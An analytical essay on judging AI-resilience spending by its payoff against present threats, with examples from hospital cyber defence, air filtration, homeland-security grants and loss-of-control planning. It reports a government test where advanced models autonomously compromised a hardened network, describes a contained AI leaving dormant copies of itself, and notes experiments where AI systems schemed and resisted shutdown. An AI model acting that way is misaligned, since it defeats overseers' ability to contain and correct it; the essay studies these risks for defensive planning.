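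The table still leaves out patients who survive but come to harm. With a 4% chance of attack and one death per four attacks, the programme falls short by $74,000 a year. Non-fatal harm would make up the difference if it came to $3.7 million per attack, or $740 per person for an attack that disrupts the care of 5,000 people. Losing a hospital's records for several weeks could plausibly do that much harm, so the programme may well pay off for the country as a whole, but that conclusion would depend on a loss that nobody has measured properly.

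The hospital can split the programme in two to see whether either part is worth buying on its own. Suppose the recovery measures cost $100,000 and would cut the ransomware loss by 30% on their own, while the security maintenance costs $200,000 and provides the other 20%. Recovery saves $120,000 on ransomware and $50,000 on ordinary failures, well above its cost. Maintenance saves only $80,000, which is less than its cost. The hospital should buy the recovery measures on present threats alone, even though the whole package costs more than it saves.

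Maintenance is also worth less in a national calculation if it only diverts attackers to another hospital. Faster recovery doesn't have this problem, and it may even discourage attackers by making hospitals less willing to pay them. These figures aren't enough to determine how much any one hospital should spend on maintenance. A hospital with badly outdated systems might prevent far more than 20% of its losses for the same money. The right amount could also change if AI makes attacks more frequent, a possibility deliberately left out of the test.

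### What a billion dollars would have to prevent

OpenAI announced a much larger programme in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September. It committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak cybersecurity models and products, together with training and technical support. OpenAI wants defenders to use the subsidy within six months. It is giving priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and other organisations with little to spend on security.

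OpenAI says the models can help defenders find weaknesses, decide which are most serious, and write and test repairs. It reports that water systems used similar help after recent attacks and kept running while their staff checked and repaired the software. These are the company's claims about products it sells. OpenAI says it made the commitment because AI-enabled attacks will become far more common in the coming months. Protection against those attacks belongs in A, the extra payoff if the AI threat arrives. The present-threat test would need a separate estimate of how well the programme protects against ordinary criminals and faulty software.

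The result could depend on which loss figure we use. If we use the FBI's $32.3 million for ransomware, the programme would have to stop every reported attack in the country for 31 years to prevent $1 billion in losses. If instead half of the 460 attacks on health care hit hospitals and cost $10 million each, hospitals alone lose $2.3 billion a year, and preventing 43% of one year's losses would be enough. Few funders would accept the first calculation once they knew what the FBI's figure leaves out, but the second relies on an average based on very little evidence.

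The $1 billion is not quite C either. It measures subsidised access, which may cost OpenAI less to provide than customers would normally pay. It also leaves out what utilities have to pay staff to test and install the repairs, and finding weaknesses prevents no losses if nobody has time to fix them. A water utility also has a particular reason to count its customers' losses, which may be far larger than its own because customers can't switch to another supplier during a shutdown.

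OpenAI is starting with a pilot for public bodies and water systems, run with an organisation that shares cyber threat information among state and local governments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that OpenAI has not said how many will take part at first. That number affects how well the payoff can be measured. Suppose 100 utilities join, another 100 wait, and each has a 4% yearly chance of a serious attack. Even if the programme halves that chance for those that join, we would expect two attacks in the first group and four in the second after a year, a difference that could easily be luck. Timed drills could provide more evidence by measuring how long each utility takes to repair a known weakness and restore its systems from backups.

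## Checking that protection against today's threats carries over to AI-enabled ones

The recovery measures in the hospital example pass the present-threat test. That is a good reason to buy them, but it doesn't show how the hospital would fare in an AI-enabled attack.

To find that out, the hospital needs to estimate the carry-over, which is the share of a measure's protection against present threats that still holds against AI-enabled ones. If backups and drills prevent 30% of the loss from an ordinary attack but only 15% of the loss from an AI-enabled one, the carry-over is 50%. Call the carry-over k, the share of present losses prevented r, and the extra loss from the AI threat L. The extra payoff is then

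A = k × r × L.

People who describe filters or backups as AI defences often assume that k is 1 without saying so.

A measure that passes on its present payoff is still worth funding if k is low, but a low k can change which measure a funder should choose. Suppose two measures each cost 100. The first has a present payoff of 130 and no carry-over. The second has a present payoff of 110, prevents 30% of present losses and has full carry-over. If the AI threat would cause losses of 2,000, the second measure's A is 600. After costs, the first is worth 30 and the second is worth 10 + 600p, so the second is better once p exceeds 3.3%. A funder with money set aside for AI resilience who looked only at N would buy the first and get no protection against AI.

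### Why coping with today's climate may not be enough

Climate planners have had this problem for longer. Dilling, Daly and colleagues (2015), in *The dynamics of vulnerability*, argue that "no regrets" measures against today's droughts and floods may not be enough to prepare for climate change, and can leave a place more vulnerable. They reviewed research on natural hazards and climate adaptation, and they give reasons why this can happen but don't estimate how often it does.

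An earlier presentation of the project, Dilling and colleagues' *The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation*, lists six reasons why protection against familiar weather may not carry over to climate change. A community's vulnerability depends on how severe the hazard is, so a town that manages ordinary dry summers may do badly in a much longer drought. Getting through routine bad years is also different from adapting to a lasting change. The town's economy and population keep changing, and experience of familiar weather does not necessarily lead people to prepare for unfamiliar weather. The last two reasons are that the protection itself can reduce flexibility or move the risk to other people or another part of the system.

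The main example is water conservation in cities. Suppose a town has 1,000 households that each use 300 litres a day, including 100 litres on the lawn. If a drought cuts the supply by a third, the town can get by with a ban on watering lawns. If every household then replaces its lawn with gravel, each uses 200 litres a day, and the town is safer as long as it keeps the saved water in reserve. But if the town uses the saved water to supply 500 new homes, total use returns to 300,000 litres a day, with no lawn watering left to cut. The next drought of the same size cuts into water for washing and cooking. Water researchers call this loss of slack "demand hardening".

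Dilling and colleagues interviewed officials from 20 city water systems and gave results for 19. Officials from 15 of these systems mentioned conservation outside droughts, and officials from 10 mentioned lost flexibility as a drawback. The officials were still mostly satisfied with conservation, and the study did not settle how much demand hardening will matter as the climate changes. The researchers suggested that well-resourced systems weigh the trade-offs of conservation instead of calling it "no regrets".

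A hospital could make a similar mistake. If it moves all its backups to one outside company and stops training staff to run the wards on paper, it may recover faster from a typical attack but be worse off than before if someone attacks that company. The climate comparison probably understates the difficulty, because attackers, unlike droughts, look for the weakest point in a defence.

### Four questions that predict carry-over

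Nobody can measure carry-over against an attack that has not happened, but the answers to four questions give some idea of it.

1. **Does the measure block a route of harm that both threats share?** Offline backups help a hospital recover locked files whoever locked them. They do nothing about an attacker who steals patients' records and publishes them.
2. **Does it hold at greater scale and speed?** A bank employee who telephones customers about suspicious payments can stop ten frauds a day, but not ten thousand.
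3. **Can an adversary adapt to it?** Storms don't respond to a backup generator. Criminals who learn what a fraud filter looks for will change their messages.
4. **Does it survive many simultaneous failures?** Plans for ordinary emergencies often rely on help from a neighbour who is not having an emergency.

Simultaneous failures can greatly reduce the carry-over. Suppose ten hospitals share one expert team that can restore a hospital's computers in 5 days, while a hospital on its own needs 30. If criminals attack one hospital, the team saves it 25 days. If they attack all ten on the same day, the team restores the first hospital on day 5, the second on day 10, and so on, until the remaining hospitals recover by themselves on day 30. The first five hospitals save 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 days and the rest save none, an average of 7.5. If losses are proportional to the days lost, the carry-over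 is 7.5/25, or 30%, even though the attack on each hospital was ordinary.

**Air cleaning** works against natural and engineered airborne viruses alike, because filters catch both, but it doesn't protect against a disease that spreads through food or touch. An adversary can do little to change how filters work. The filters in one school don't depend on those in another, but all of them need electricity and replacement parts, which could run short in a bad pandemic.

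Filters would protect less well against a much more contagious virus. In the standard model of airborne infection, a person who breathes in an average of d infectious doses has a 1 − e^(−d) chance of infection. If d is 0.1, a filter that halves the virus in the air lowers that chance from 9.5% to 4.9%, preventing about half of infections. If d is 3, the same filter lowers it only from 95% to 78%, preventing 18%. About 37% of the filter's protection therefore carries over from the first case to the second. Filters would still be useful, since even a modest reduction slows an outbreak, but less useful than their record against colds might suggest. These figures come from a model, and trials have yet to settle how many everyday infections cleaner air prevents.

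There is some precedent for work on **vaccines for known virus families** helping against a new threat. Sharfstein and Lurie (2023) write in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* that research prompted by the 2003 SARS outbreak helped American scientists quickly identify vaccine targets on the Covid virus, which is also a coronavirus. Work on better flu vaccines had also advanced mRNA technology. In both cases knowledge carried over, but the vaccines still had to go through trials and production. The example also involves two natural viruses, and an adversary might use something outside the families that the vaccines cover. A stockpile could then be useless, though the factories and trained staff would still be useful. Several outbreaks at once would compete for the same factories.

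**Routine software patching** means installing the updates that fix known flaws. It blocks a route that human and AI-assisted attackers share, but it depends heavily on speed. Suppose a hospital installs updates once a month, and new ones appear at random times in between. If attackers take 20 days to start exploiting a flaw after its fix appears, the hospital will have fixed two-thirds of the flaws before attacks begin. If they take one day, it will have fixed one in thirty, which is a twentieth as many, so the carry-over is 5%. Daily updates would restore the protection but leave less time for testing, and a faulty update can crash computers, as CrowdStrike's did. Patching also does nothing about a flaw that only the attacker has found.

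### What AI-assisted attacks have looked like so far

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency found that attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It added that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

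This is the best evidence that ordinary cyber defences also work against AI-enabled attacks, and it comes from real incidents. But the attackers it describes mostly combine freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access, so it can't establish how well the same defences would work against stronger models. The NCSC also noted that the current tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but that later ones may not be.

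AI is already helping people find and fix software flaws faster. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. This is good for defenders in the long run, but a hospital with two technicians has to install all those fixes. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, so defenders' workload had grown before most of the additional attacks arrived.

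### The UK test of a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a less reassuring result on 1 December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, without human help, took over AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built to test how far a model can get in an attack.

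Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices and, unlike earlier ranges, contained no weakness planted for the models to find.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI found that when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier, weakly defended range in April, it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

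Defences that completely stopped one model therefore failed to stop the next ones at all. The model that succeeded in all twelve attempts might not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would do as well about one time in twenty. But even with any plausible allowance for luck, this network could not hold off these models under the conditions of the test.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. The public may later get similar abilities from models anyone can download. AISI found in 2025 that these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability. It later measured a smaller gap, but warned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

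The network also had no person or AI system investigating alerts or responding to the attack, only automated protection on its computers. A security team might have noticed something during the 15 hours of a typical run, especially if the models were as noisy as the tools that the NCSC has seen, but the test provides no evidence either way. It measures whether the barriers hold when nobody is watching them, as is the case at many small organisations at night.

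A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers on the outside. The runs are therefore weak evidence of how well a network's outer defences would hold.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits of the test. The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, so the test can't show whether a fully patched network would have resisted the attacks. AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations now use cloud services. In some ways it was probably harder to attack than a real network, because it had no staff to fool and no forgotten old equipment. AISI also said that a larger budget or a human guide could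 have improved the models' results.

The test and the NCSC's November findings are compatible. Good practice stops nearly all reported AI-assisted attacks, but it did not stop the strongest models on an undefended network. The protection the hospital gets from security maintenance therefore probably carries over well to AI-enabled attacks this year, but this carry-over could fall quickly once criminals have better models. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that advances in these models change their risk calculation.

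Recovery measures may keep more of their value, because they don't depend on keeping the attacker out. An offline copy of the hospital's records is as useful after an AI-enabled attack as after an ordinary one, provided the attacker couldn't reach the copy or corrupt the data before the hospital copied it. But AISI did not test recovery, and a wave of attacks could use up the help that recovery plans rely on, as the example of the ten hospitals shows.

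### How many emergency capabilities serve two purposes

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the United States invested heavily in defences against more than one kind of threat. Within four years the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments, mainly to prepare for terrorism. Fire chiefs and emergency managers wanted equipment they could also use in floods and fires.

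The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the descriptions of 36 capabilities that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted emergency services to have, such as search and rescue or the treatment of mass casualties. Its report *Homeland Security* (2005) classes 30 of them as useful for both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. DHS officials reviewed the classification and agreed with it. One expert described the response at the Pentagon on 11 September as five familiar routines carried out together: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

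Five of the six capabilities specific to terrorism concerned prevention, mostly through intelligence, and the sixth was the protection of critical infrastructure. All 21 response capabilities and all 3 recovery capabilities served every hazard. This supports the idea that measures for dealing with damage carry over better than measures for stopping an attack. It also fits the shared-route question, because a collapsed building needs the same rescue team whatever brought it down, while the events leading up to a bombing have nothing in common with those leading up to an earthquake.

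The 83% figure is a share of entries on a list, so it depends on how DHS divided that list. DHS split response into 21 entries but prevention into only 5. If it had grouped the response entries into 5, the same analysis would have found 14 shared capabilities out of 20, or 70%. GAO also interviewed 69 local emergency departments and state officials in ten states, but it chose them to cover different conditions and said their answers did not represent other departments.

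More importantly, GAO compared what the capabilities are for, not how well they work. It warned that a terrorist attack could require more capabilities at the same time, or more people and equipment for each. A town with an excellent rescue team might still be unable to handle four collapsed buildings. GAO noted that without comparable performance standards, it was hard to tell what the grants had achieved.

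### Did biodefence money improve ordinary public health?

Supporters of the spending on bioterrorism also promised benefits for everyday public health. This reverses the present-threat argument, since the money was meant for the rare threat and the everyday benefit was secondary. But both arguments assume that the same measures help against both kinds of threat, and researchers could check for the everyday benefit without waiting for an attack.

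Early impressions were fairly good. *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (Staiti, Katz and Hoadley, 2003) drew on visits to 12 communities chosen to represent the country and found stronger public health infrastructure, better communication between agencies and higher public standing for health departments. Preparedness work also took staff away from other programmes, at first only modestly. Concern grew when the government began a smallpox vaccination campaign, which people feared was diverting resources from routine immunisation and screening. The visits took place in 2002 and 2003, too soon to see lasting effects.

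*Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a similar burst of improvement, in which many of the country's roughly 2,000 such laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and extended their hours, but the surge in spending was brief. A working group of the Century Foundation, a think tank, also found considerable improvements but substantial remaining weaknesses, according to Infection Control Today's *Are bioterrorism dollars making us safer*.

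The most direct test of whether federal bioterrorism preparedness money improves the whole public health system is *Does Federal Assistance to Health Departments for Bioterrorism Preparedness Improve Local Public Health Activity?* (Avery and Wright, 2010), which analysed 850 local health departments that had answered a national survey in 2005. Departments with more of this money did more in epidemiology, the work of tracking and investigating disease, but the money had no significant relationship with other measures of public health activity. Avery and Wright concluded that the evidence cast doubt on the claim that the funds would improve the whole system.

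A single survey can't fully separate the effect of the money from other differences between departments, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the money had no effect. The pattern is still believable, because the same epidemiologists investigate anthrax and food poisoning but are of little use to programmes for dental health or prenatal care. In *Federal Funds Support Health Departments but Leadership is Key*, Avery told Infection Control Today that the wider benefit was limited, but that no programmes seemed to be suffering because of the emphasis on preparedness.

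Covid then tested the whole system much more harshly. In October 2019 an international index had ranked the United States first for readiness, with 83.5 points out of 100. A little over two years after the pandemic began, more than a million Americans had died. Sharfstein and Lurie credit two decades of investment in drugs and vaccines with real successes, above all the rapid development of Covid vaccines, but argue that the rest of the preparedness programme relied on "unstated, untested, and untrue assumptions" about the basic capacity of health departments.

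Those departments had lost tens of thousands of workers after the 2008 financial crisis. Some preparedness teams had a cupboard full of expensive new computers while their colleagues' budgets fell every year. When Covid came, many departments lacked the staff to trace contacts and the data systems to report cases. Sharfstein and Lurie do not blame the preparedness money for these cuts, and their account is a history, so it can't show how the country would have done without that money. It does suggest that any claim that protection will carry over should also be checked for whether the people and systems the measure depends on will still be there, such as the staff who change a school's air filters.

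### Buying before the evidence is in

Cyber defences are easier to test than most others, because AISI can let a model attack a simulated company, but nobody can release an engineered virus to test the filters. For many AI resilience measures, evidence on whether protection carries over to AI-enabled threats will come late, or only after the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to appear. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait may leave society exposed.

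The dilemma is milder for a measure that passes the present-threat test, as long as the buyer doesn't cancel another AI defence because it believes it is already protected. That false confidence is perhaps the most likely way for a sound purchase to do harm.

The hospital can also use the drills it already pays for to learn something about whether its protection would carry over to AI-enabled threats. Staff usually practise restoring one system while everything else works. They could sometimes practise with the backup supplier out of reach, neighbouring hospitals closed to new patients and several systems down together. If restoring records takes two days in the ordinary drill and twelve in the harder one, the hospital has found a weakness that the ordinary drill could not have revealed, and it can look for the step that caused the delay.

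## Judging the measures the test rejects

The hospital's backups and drills save enough during ordinary attacks and breakdowns to cover their cost, but its security maintenance does not. A funder of AI resilience has to judge a wider range of proposals, including some made only because AI exists. Based on the estimates so far, these proposals fall into three groups.

| Result | Measure | Reason |
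|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | Spare vaccine factories | They prevent losses of $539 billion for an extra $35 billion |
| Clear pass | Hospital backups and recovery drills | They save $170,000 a year and cost $100,000 |
| Pass under generous counting | Classroom air cleaners | A school breaks even only if they prevent about 13% of pupils' infections, but a country that counts seasonal deaths breaks even at 1.7% |
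| Pass under generous counting | Screening of DNA orders | It passes only if AI-assisted misuse counts as a present threat |
| Fail | Tracking incidents caused by AI agents | It prevents almost nothing unless AI agents do harm |
| Fail | Planning for loss of control over an AI system | Most of it has no use unless an AI system escapes control |

Many of these figures rest on invented inputs, so better data could change the result for any of the first four measures. The results for the two measures that failed are more certain, because no new estimate of flu or burglary would make them pass.

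Lists of AI defences tend to mix the groups. Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* recommends air filtration and wastewater monitoring alongside research on aligning AI systems and better protection against the theft of frontier models.

How many measures fail the test depends partly on which threats a list covers. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose ways to measure a country's resilience to AI-assisted cyber, chemical and biological attacks. As we should expect from a list limited to old kinds of attack, nearly everything they would measure is useful even without AI, such as how quickly organisations install security updates and how large the stocks of medicines are. When they tried the framework on Australia, they found gaps in areas including stockpiles and basic cybersecurity. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*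 (2026) extends the framework to AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Agents that people understand well individually may still create unknown threats when they interact, and a defence against those threats helps much less against flu or theft.

### Two measures that fail

A register of agent incidents would collect cases such as an agent deleting a company's records or making unapproved payments, so that other users could guard against the same fault. Narayanan and Kapoor want such reporting to be mandatory. They point out that the existing AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, which are selective.

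The register does nothing about natural disease, storms or burglary, so its payoff is about zero on the strict N, which leaves out harm that depends on AI, and it fails at any price. It can still pass on the current N, which counts every loss at today's level. Suppose that agents' mistakes cost a country's businesses $200 million a year, and that a register costing $5 million a year helps them avoid 4% of this, saving $8 million. Someone who regards AI catastrophe as science fiction could still support the register because it reduces losses that businesses already face.

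Planning for loss of control is harder to justify by the present losses it would prevent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The paper proposes that responders first contain the systems by cutting them off from data centres, networks or, in the worst case, electricity. Responders then have to remove the threat before they restore anything, since a contained system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

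Gruetzemacher recommends two kinds of preparation. One keeps containment physically possible, for instance by building robots that stop working unless equipment under human control keeps renewing their authorisation. The other secures food, medicines and power during a shutdown, so that leaders would be willing to order one. Gruetzemacher notes that this work could have benefits beyond reducing AI risk.

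A new description can therefore move part of the plan into another group. Suppose a city spends 10 on keeping its waterworks, pharmacies and hospitals running for three days with their AI systems and networks switched off, and ordinary outages are frequent enough for that spending to return 15. A reviewer who reads "loss-of-control planning" on the cover might put N at zero, while one who reads "continuity of essential services" would probably count the 15. The city is buying the same thing either way, so the second description only corrects the first reviewer's mistake.

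Redescribing a measure can also mislead. A shutdown to contain an AI system could last for weeks, because removing the threat takes time. Suppose that extending the city's preparations from three days to thirty costs another 40 but saves only another 4 in ordinary outages, because few last that long. The whole project then costs 50 and repays 19, so it fails the test even if it is called outage protection. An advocate could also take the three-day project and add a plan for disconnecting data centres, which costs 3 and has no present payoff. The package would still pass, because it would cost 13 and repay 15. The reviewer should therefore ask for N for each part, as the hospital did.

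*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* observes that building a technology into critical infrastructure exposes society to its failure. If a hospital comes to depend on an AI system, an ordinary fault at the company that runs it could halt work on the wards. Being able to manage without the system would be valuable even if no AI ever escapes control. But this benefit depends on AI, so it belongs in the current N and not in the strict one.

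### A requirement or a fast track

Whether the test screens out AI-only measures depends on how a funder uses it. If the funder requires measures to pass, every AI-only measure fails, even if the AI threat is certain and enormous, because N is zero when all of a measure's benefits depend on AI. If the funder uses the test as a fast track, AI-only measures can still be funded. The funder approves whatever passes without debating AI, then reviews the rest in the ordinary way, estimating the extra payoff A and the probability p.

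The advocates discussed so far do not require every measure to help against present non-AI threats. Narayanan and Kapoor include AI-only measures, such as research on AI risks, in their "no regret" groups. Even for policies that might make a superintelligent system harder to control, they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control to AI decision-makers alongside election manipulation and cyberterrorism. The *International AI Safety Report* lists both human oversight of AI systems and DNA screening as resilience measures, and Zaremba says the technical problem of alignment remains critical to the OpenAI Foundation's work. Newman probably comes closest to requiring this, by offering shared fixes instead of a fight over regulation, but that is advice on where to find agreement.

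The *International AI Safety Report* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", and a measure's benefit against present threats is one of the few things a reviewer can check. That is a reason to require such a benefit, but the requirement would leave some dangers with no defence, however good the evidence for them became.

A fast track can also become a requirement without anyone deciding that it should. If a fund has $100 million and receives $150 million worth of proposals that pass the test, approving them as they arrive leaves no money for proposals that fail it.

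### Are some AI risks too speculative to count?

A funder might defend the requirement by saying that nobody can properly review a rejected measure, because the review needs p and nobody knows p. Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw that conclusion, but they provide much of the argument for it when they say that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no useful record of similar events and no precise model, so they give personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

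Narayanan and Kapoor also call a risk speculative if it may really be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements showed which. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where a forecast of 10% over a decade mostly reflects the unpredictability of events. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, in the same category as the asteroid.

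The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagrees, and its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the distinction fails even for nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Unknown facts could be decisive for both dangers, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The AI Futures Project admits that AI is harder to forecast but considers this a matter of degree.

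That seems right about the numbers. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite one estimate that the yearly risk of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis is between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range. They also mention that AI researchers' answers in one survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI forecasts. So the evidence for both kinds of forecast is poor.

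But wide disagreement doesn't make nuclear war speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Nobody expects research to show that the risk is zero, since the weapons exist and one country has used them. The distinction still holds, but it doesn't follow that a funder can ignore speculative risks. Although the asteroid's true risk might have been zero, astronomers took more measurements instead of ignoring it.

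Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research, but whether research is enough depends on whether it produces an answer before the threat arrives. Suppose a defence costs 100, is worth 5,000 if the threat is real and nothing otherwise, and the chance that the threat is real is 3%. Buying now is worth 3% of 5,000, minus 100, which is 50 on average. Now suppose research costing 10 would settle whether the threat is real. If the answer is sure to come in time, waiting for it and buying only if the threat is real is worth 3% of 4,900, minus 10, which is 137. If there is only a 40% chance that the answer comes in time, waiting is worth about 49, slightly less than buying now.

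The astronomers had seven years. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades. Much of their disagreement about speculative risks may be about whether there is time to wait.

The AI Futures Project also argues that being very uncertain doesn't justify acting as if we were sure of safety. It gives the example of Covid in early March 2020, when some people thought the prediction of a global pandemic relied on too many unproven assumptions to worry about. It also mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a possible counterexample, and one example can't show how often such warnings are right. The principle is still sound. If a measure is worth buying whenever the chance of the threat exceeds 0.1%, a funder who refuses it is acting as if the chance were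 lower, even if they decline to give a number.

People can invent endless threats that nobody can rule out, and a funder who paid for a defence against each of them would soon run out of money, so there has to be some evidence for a threat first. There is some for loss of control. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI systems schemed and resisted being shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. That is a reason to think the danger is manageable, but not to treat it as invented.

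Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say it needs a stronger justification, especially if investing in resilience would be less restrictive. This is a serious objection to requiring a licence to train AI models, but a weak one to a shutdown plan that binds only officials. They themselves contrast licences with funding for defences.

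The AI Futures Project also supports mandatory incident reporting. So a measure can fail the present-threat test even though it already has the agreement the test was supposed to make possible.

### Suspicious convergence

A funder who uses the test only as a fast track may still find that the best AI defences are the ones they already wanted to buy. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016) describes a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he decides that the opera is best for that too. Lewis was writing about charity, but by the same reasoning, the best defence against today's threats is unlikely to also be the best defence against threats from AI.

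Specialisation is part of the reason. People who run fast tend to throw well, but elite sprinters train for sprinting and neglect throwing. Chance matters too. If there are many candidates, some candidate ranked slightly below the top on one standard will usually score higher than the leader on another.

Suppose a funder scores many measures against both flu and engineered pandemics, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores follow bell curves, the best measure against flu will, on average, beat a typical measure against engineered pandemics by half as much as the best measure against engineered pandemics would. That is a good result, though well short of the best. Lewis likewise expects the best option for one cause to often be pretty good for another.

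The argument therefore leaves a pass intact, because passing only means that a measure is worth its cost. It counts against anyone who goes on to say that the measures that pass are also the best AI defences. Lewis suggests looking for people who accept an important new consideration and then keep all their old priorities. A health agency that began to worry about AI this year, and has the same shopping list as last year, should be able to explain why. (Lewis adds that someone can be biased and still be right, and admits to having made this kind of argument for charities that fight poverty.)

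Someone defending the health agency could reply that opera and human welfare have little to do with each other, whereas flu and an engineered virus can spread through the same air. Some overlap is expected when threats exploit the same weaknesses. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, relies on such an overlap in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a general boost to the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these make an 18-fold cut, for which he gives a range of perhaps 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. He relies on a separate measure, widespread real-time virus sequencing, to catch a biological weapon that spreads quietly.

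These figures for cuts in transmission are rough guesses, though measures that achieved them would pass the present-threat test at almost any price. Cleaner air can cut transmission fourfold only if at least three-quarters of transmission happens in air that the equipment reaches, and trials have found nothing close to that. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a tenfold cut would not stop its spread.

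The idea of shared weaknesses is more convincing than these figures. It gives a reason to expect a high correlation between the two kinds of benefit, and Lewis accepts that such a correlation would make convergence less surprising. But it doesn't show that the same measure is best for both. Vaccination might be the best measure against flu, and air cleaning the best against a new virus. The idea also applies only where threats share a route, such as indoor air or unpatched software, and fewer present threats resemble an AI system that escapes control.

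Shulman and Thornley think that many of the best ways to protect humanity's long-term survival also save lives cheaply in the near term, but they treat preventing nuclear war as a partial exception. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century and a 0.1% chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects. By those estimates, preventing nuclear war is an excellent way to save people alive today but ranks lower as a way to protect the distant future.

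### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

A measure that fails the test is still worth its cost if the chance of the AI threat is above the threshold, (C − N)/A. In October 2025 RAND published a report with similar reasoning about what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

The threshold for an AI-only measure can be very low, even if we care only about people alive today. Baum (2015) pointed out in *The far future argument for confronting catastrophic threats to humanity* that much can be done to prevent catastrophes without appealing to the interests of people who might live thousands or millions of years from now. Shulman and Thornley make a similar case with figures for the US government.

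Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply a 17% chance of such an event over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. They list measures against all three threats that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and expect the measures to reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

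Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction, which raises the benefits to more than five times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

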